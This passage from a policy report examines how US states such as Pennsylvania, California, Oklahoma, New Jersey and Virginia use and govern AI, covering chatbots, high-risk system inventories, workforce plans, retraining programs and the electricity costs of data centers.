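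Pennsylvania has also put AI into services that residents use directly. Since October 2025, the Department of Human Services has used it to check uploaded documents for blurred images and other problems. By the time of the announcement, the system had scanned nearly 400,000 documents and flagged about 30% of them. These counts are better evidence than the pilot's time savings, which employees estimated, but they do not show how many flags were correct or how much sooner families received their benefits.

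The state uses AI more cautiously in its unemployment chatbots. The Department of Labor & Industry rebuilt them in June 2025 with AI that recognizes different ways of asking a question but answers only with text that staff have approved. Other questions go to a person. The number of customers whose queries the benefits chatbot handled entirely rose by about 65%. That could mean more people got the answer they needed, but some of the rise may come from more people using the chatbot or giving up.

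Pennsylvania issued rules on AI in state hiring in March 2026, according to the state's *Timeline of AI Milestones*. Managers and applicants can use generative AI for tasks such as drafting and practicing, but not to make hiring decisions or answer interview questions.

New Jersey has also introduced an AI assistant for its staff, and California tested one called Poppy, which drafts documents and researches policy using models such as Anthropic's Claude. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* reported that 67 departments gave input during Poppy's pilot and that a statewide rollout would begin in July 2026.

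### Do inventories work?

An inventory is supposed to tell officials and the public which AI systems an agency uses. California has two. The one under Newsom's 2023 order covers only high-risk generative AI. A separate law from the same year, AB 302, requires an annual public report on all high-risk automated decision systems.

The public cannot see the first inventory. When the news organization CalMatters asked for a copy, the technology department declined. Its chief information security officer called releasing it an unnecessary security risk.

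The second inventory began when the California Department of Technology asked 204 state bodies to report their high-risk systems. None of the 198 that replied reported any, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025).

CalMatters cast doubt on two agencies' answers. The corrections department was using COMPAS software to score prisoners. The employment department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people in late 2020 after a Thomson Reuters tool gave applicants fraud scores. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, found the result surprising because the law specifically mentions systems that produce scores. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, an advocacy group, argued that agencies needed a broader definition of high-risk if the current one did not cover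 the fraud-scoring tool.

Jonathan Porat, the technology department's chief technology officer, replied that agencies interpret the law for themselves and that the department relies on what they report. Agencies have several ways to rule a system out, because the definition requires a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, and a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. The law covers systems that merely "assist" a human decision, so an agency's argument that a score does not count because an employee makes the final decision would be weak.

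In June 2026, the state published a very different answer. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* lists six systems in use:

| System | Agency | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Which rehabilitation programs a prisoner should enter |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Priority for education, access to reentry programs and level of parole supervision |
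| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Penalties for parole violations and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | California State University | Whether a student cheated in an exam |
| Turnitin AI writing detection | California State University | Whether a student used AI to write an assignment |
| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect | Employment | Whether to ask an unemployment claimant for more information |

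It also lists a tool in development that checks cannabis packaging and an abandoned trial of a custom chatbot that screened job applications.

The legal definition had not changed between the two reports, and KPBS noted that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. Much of the increase therefore came from better reporting rather than new systems. The technology department attributed the increase to examining agencies' answers more thoroughly this time, including by meeting with them to ask about their systems.

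But the report describes such interviews only with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. Six agencies withdrew seven systems, and most of the withdrawals look reasonable. A science museum, for instance, had listed a system whose automated features it had switched off. These interviews can catch agencies that report too much, but the problem in the first round was that agencies reported too little.

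Some gaps come from the law, which does not cover courts, local governments or school districts. KPBS also noted that the inventory leaves out Poppy, the state's generative AI pilots and the California State University's contract for ChatGPT. A general writing assistant may fall outside the definition because it does not normally score people or recommend decisions about them, but an employee could use one to help judge an application.

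The second report is still much more useful than the first. In 2025, the employment department would not tell CalMatters whether it still used the fraud algorithm from 2020. A year later, the inventory confirmed that the department was using a Thomson Reuters fraud tool. The university acknowledged research showing that AI-writing detectors can wrongly flag students, especially non-native English speakers. According to the report, prisoners with the highest score on the Static Risk Assessment cannot enter certain community reentry programs. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner who wants to challenge one must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

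None of the six systems in use is described as generative AI. The cannabis tool, which uses an OpenAI model, went through the state's generative AI risk assessment, but a new system for scoring prisoners would need one only if it included generative AI.

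## What did the governors expect AI to do for jobs and growth?

Governors of both parties expected AI to make state employees more productive and to attract new companies, but they disagreed about what should happen to employees whose work AI could do. Governor Kevin Stitt of Oklahoma wanted the state to employ fewer of them, while Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania promised that AI would not replace state workers.

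### Oklahoma's plan for a smaller public workforce

Stitt's task force finished its work in December 2023 with a strategy for state agencies and another for businesses. The agency strategy starts from a labor shortage, according to StateScoop's *Oklahoma AI task force recommends government workforce reduction in final report*. The task force estimated that Oklahoma had 100,000 job vacancies but only 65,000 unemployed people. Federal, state and local government employed 21% of the state's workers. The task force reasoned that if AI took over administrative tasks, some of those people could move to private firms, and government's share of the workforce could fall to 13%.

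The task force called 13% "an ideal percentage", and Route Fifty's *How Oklahoma has embraced ‘accountable innovation’* (2026) attributes a similar phrase to Stitt. The strategy also mentions cutting public employment by 40%, which is nearly the same target because it would lower the figure from 21% to 12.6%. The task force's model was Japan, where it said each robot introduced in the 1980s could do the work of three people. Oklahoma's version would be "digital employees", AI systems that answer routine questions online and replace call center staff. In Oklahoma Voice's *How can Oklahoma address artificial intelligence?* (2024), Stitt spoke of "cutting redundant positions and replacing some positions with AI technology".

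The labor shortage was much too small to justify a cut of that size. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* series shows 359,600 government jobs in Oklahoma in 2023, or 20.5% of the state's roughly 1.76 million nonfarm jobs. Reaching 13% would have meant moving about 131,000 people into private work, nearly four times the 35,000 vacancies left over in the task force's argument and more than all 100,000 vacancies. Even if unemployed people filled none of the vacancies, private firms would have had to create tens of thousands of extra jobs. The workers would also have needed the right skills, since a former call center employee cannot fill a nursing vacancy without training.

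Most of the jobs are also beyond a governor's reach. The bank's most recent figures for state, local and federal employment show who the employers are:

| Level of government | Jobs in Oklahoma | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 240,000 | May 2026 |
| State | 89,200 | April 2026 |
| Federal | 49,200 | December 2025 |

Lowering government's share of Oklahoma jobs to 13% would require cutting more jobs than the state government has in total. KGOU (2025) reported a narrower official count, which put the number of state employees at 31,262 in February 2025. If all of them had moved to private companies, government's share would still have been about 19%.

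*Artificial Intelligence Supplemental Strategy to Support Businesses in Oklahoma* (2023), the task force's strategy for businesses, encourages private firms to adopt "digital FTEs", AI systems that do the work of full-time employees. Firms that did so might need fewer of the people leaving government. The strategy also cites a study of stock analysts in which AI did better than people when information was plentiful and transparent, but people remained competitive when the work called for institutional knowledge. Combining the two had the greatest potential for accuracy. That finding supports giving employees AI tools more than replacing them.

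Government's share of Oklahoma jobs is no closer to 13%. It has since risen slightly, to 20.8% in 2025, as public employers added about 12,000 jobs. Most public employees work for local governments, so the increase is weak evidence of how Stitt's own agencies used AI.

Oklahoma did carry out the task force's recommendation to create a chief AI officer, and Tai Phan took the post (Hill 2025, *State appoints new A.I. chief*). In practice, the state then moved toward Pennsylvania's position. By February 2026, according to Route Fifty, Phan was describing the state's main focus as "amplifying the workforce", and Oklahoma was using AI to audit its purchasing data and fix errors. The state's guidance for agencies, *Enabling Accountable Innovation for Public Value*, also refers to using AI to "augment the workforce".

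### Pennsylvania's promise to state workers

Stitt and Shapiro both expected AI to save time, but they planned to use that time differently. Shapiro estimated from the ChatGPT pilot that AI saved each employee eight hours a week. That figure is probably too high, but if it were right, four people working 40-hour weeks could do what five did before. Stitt's plan was for the state to cut the fifth job, while under Shapiro's promise the fifth person would stay and the team could answer more calls or process applications sooner.

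An agency could easily shrink its workforce while technically keeping the promise. If it left jobs empty when people retired, no current employee would lose a job to AI. A later governor could also drop the promise.

Pennsylvania lets some employees raise such concerns through the labor-management group at its Department of Human Services. Caseworkers can point out tasks that software handles badly or warn that a tool is adding to their workload. But the group covers only one department, and being able to discuss a tool does not give employees the right to refuse it.

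The pilot results cannot show whether the state is keeping the promise. Checking this would require counts of filled and vacant positions over several years, especially in work such as answering routine questions, where AI could replace the most labor.

### What New Jersey's workers expected

New Jersey asked its public employees about AI before it designed their training. In May and June 2024, the state's Civil Service Commission emailed a survey to 63,617 people and received 5,158 responses, about 8%. The NJ AI Task Force's *Your Future of AI* (2024) reports these results:

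- 79% had never used generative AI at work.
- About three-quarters were interested in learning how to use it in their jobs.
- 25% were somewhat or very concerned that it would replace their job within three to five years.
- 31% were concerned about keeping up with changes at work.

The respondents chose to take part, so their answers may not represent New Jersey's public workforce. People who have no interest in AI or rarely use a computer at work may have ignored the email.

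In the same survey, 67% of respondents expected generative AI's effects to be mostly positive, but they had only two answers to choose from. They could pick a positive one about new ways of working and opportunities to learn skills, or a negative one about skill gaps that would leave untrained workers behind. Neither answer mentioned layoffs, so a respondent could choose the positive one and still expect the state to cut jobs.

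Among people who rarely or never used the tools at work, 22% said the main reason was that they did not know whether they were allowed to, while only 3% said their department prohibited it. A short, clear policy might therefore help some employees as much as a training course would. Another 26% believed, perhaps correctly in some cases, that generative AI did not apply to their work.

New Jersey's AI task force drew on four working groups for its final report in November 2024. The groups covered safe use in government, workforce training, equity and literacy, and attracting AI businesses. Participants from outside government included officials from the AFL-CIO and the Communications Workers of America, and employees of Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business.

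The training group recommended help for people at several stages of their careers:

- For students, it wanted updated school and technical education and more degree programs focused on AI.
- For adults, including those with few computer skills, it proposed free courses in places such as libraries and community centers.
- For people changing careers, it recommended combining financial help, technology apprenticeships and retraining, with an emphasis on low-income workers.
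- For freelancers and very small businesses, it suggested subsidized AI subscriptions and workshops.

The group also wanted the state's career website to track the job market in real time. Before paying to train another class of students for a job, officials could then check whether openings for it were disappearing.

New Jersey has acted on the least expensive part of this agenda, training public employees. The governor's order already required the training, and the state was rolling it out when it published the survey. The career-change program would cost far more because it would pay part of people's costs while they retrained.

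### Public money for AI companies

New Jersey's business group mainly recommended promoting programs that the state already had or was about to launch. These included a tax credit for investors in young companies, a state investment fund and the Next New Jersey Program, which offers AI companies up to $500 million in tax credits. The legislature created the Next New Jersey Program in July 2024, several months before the task force reported, so the report did not lead to those credits. The $500 million is the most the state may give up in taxes and does not measure how many jobs the program has created.

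Two of the task force's outside participants worked for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. They could explain what such companies need from a state, but CoreWeave also stood to benefit from a plan to attract AI businesses.

Massachusetts authorized new public money for a similar goal. Governor Maura Healey created a task force in February 2024 to advise on AI in the state's economy, and proposed a hub to help researchers and companies develop and use the technology. In November 2024, she signed an economic development law, the Mass Leads Act, that authorized $100 million for what became the Massachusetts AI Hub. The law lets the state borrow that amount, but a project gets money only once the administration includes it in its capital spending.

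Oklahoma's business strategy recommended tax incentives, simpler regulation and more investment in computing infrastructure. It argued that the state's surplus energy and central location would attract data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. It cited a 2017 report from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which estimated that building an average data center generates $77.7 million in wages and that the center then adds $32.5 million a year to local economic activity.

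Those estimates are a weak basis for a subsidy. They predate the recent boom in generative AI, and Oklahoma's strategy does not subtract the cost of tax breaks or give the number of permanent jobs a data center creates. Construction wages end when the building is finished, so a state that gives up tax revenue for many years needs to know what it will get after that.

Another weakness in the strategy's evidence that businesses urgently need AI is that a survey it cites came from Future Point of View, the consulting firm that helped the task force write the strategy. In the survey, 64% of organizational leaders thought competitors might adopt AI faster than they would. The firm advises clients on AI, so it benefits when they worry about falling behind.

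### Retraining in Virginia, Wisconsin and Maine

Virginia's AI Task Force set the broadest training goal of these states. It wants every working-age Virginian to receive at least basic training in AI and digital skills by 2030. When the task force reported in January 2026, the state already had a website offering free Google courses on using AI and writing effective prompts. The site also directed people to other training and to careers that use AI.

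The task force listed several ways to measure progress, including how many people are trained at the state's job centers, how many training programs add AI, and how many employers receive incentives for training staff. All of these count activity, so they don't measure whether people who took a course found work, earned more or kept a job they might have lost. Virginia also couldn't tell from these counts alone whether it had met its goal, because it would need to know what share of working-age residents had received training.

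Existing courses could continue after Governor Glenn Youngkin left office that month. The report included no budget for the broader goal, which passed to a governor who had not commissioned it.

The task force also hoped AI would help the economy by simplifying regulation. It said Virginia had already streamlined 35% of its regulatory requirements, saving residents more than $1.4 billion a year, and urged agencies to use AI to continue the work. The report does not attribute those savings to AI.

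In Wisconsin, Governor Tony Evers asked his task force to predict how generative AI would affect the state's industries, occupations and skills, and to propose changes to education and job training. State agencies could adjust existing programs to follow the task force's plan, but new spending needed approval from the Republican legislature, which often disagreed with Evers, a Democrat.

Maine's order also called for advice on preparing the economy and workforce for AI but provided no new money, so any new training program would need other funding.

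### Data centers and electricity bills

In Virginia, growth in AI also means growth in demand for power. The state has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, and the Virginia AI Task Force warned that demand on the regional power grid would rise significantly if current trends continued. It still wanted the industry to expand, and made four main recommendations:

- State agencies should work with utilities to connect large new customers and add capacity.
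- New data centers should go near power sources and transmission lines. The task force thought several sites in South and Southwest Virginia were suitable.
- Utilities should use AI to run the grid more efficiently.
- Regulators and local governments should approve power plants and transmission lines faster, and the state should speed up upgrades to existing lines.

Some data centers could get electricity directly from a power plant on or near the site. This arrangement, called "behind-the-meter" supply, reduces the strain on the public grid. But a data center may still need the grid as a backup when that plant breaks down, and someone has to pay to keep that capacity available.

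The task force said Virginia must prioritize new power generation so that residents do not face higher electricity costs. More supply can help prevent shortages that push up prices, but power plants and transmission lines are expensive, and utilities normally recover their costs through customers' bills. If a utility builds a plant mainly for one data center, household bills need not rise as long as the data center's owner pays the full cost, but households pay part of it if the utility spreads the cost across all its customers. Households could also have to pay for the plant if the data center never opens or uses much less power than its owner predicted.

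The task force noted that data center operators were already working with utilities on ways to finance new power generation. But it did not recommend requiring operators to pay the full cost of their electricity service or provide a financial guarantee in case a project fails. Without such protections, residents could subsidize the companies the state is trying to attract.

Governor Abigail Spanberger took a firmer approach to data center developers in the principles of her September 2026 order. But a governor cannot set electricity rates by executive order. In Virginia, the State Corporation Commission, an independent regulator, sets them and largely decides how a utility's costs are divided between data centers and households.
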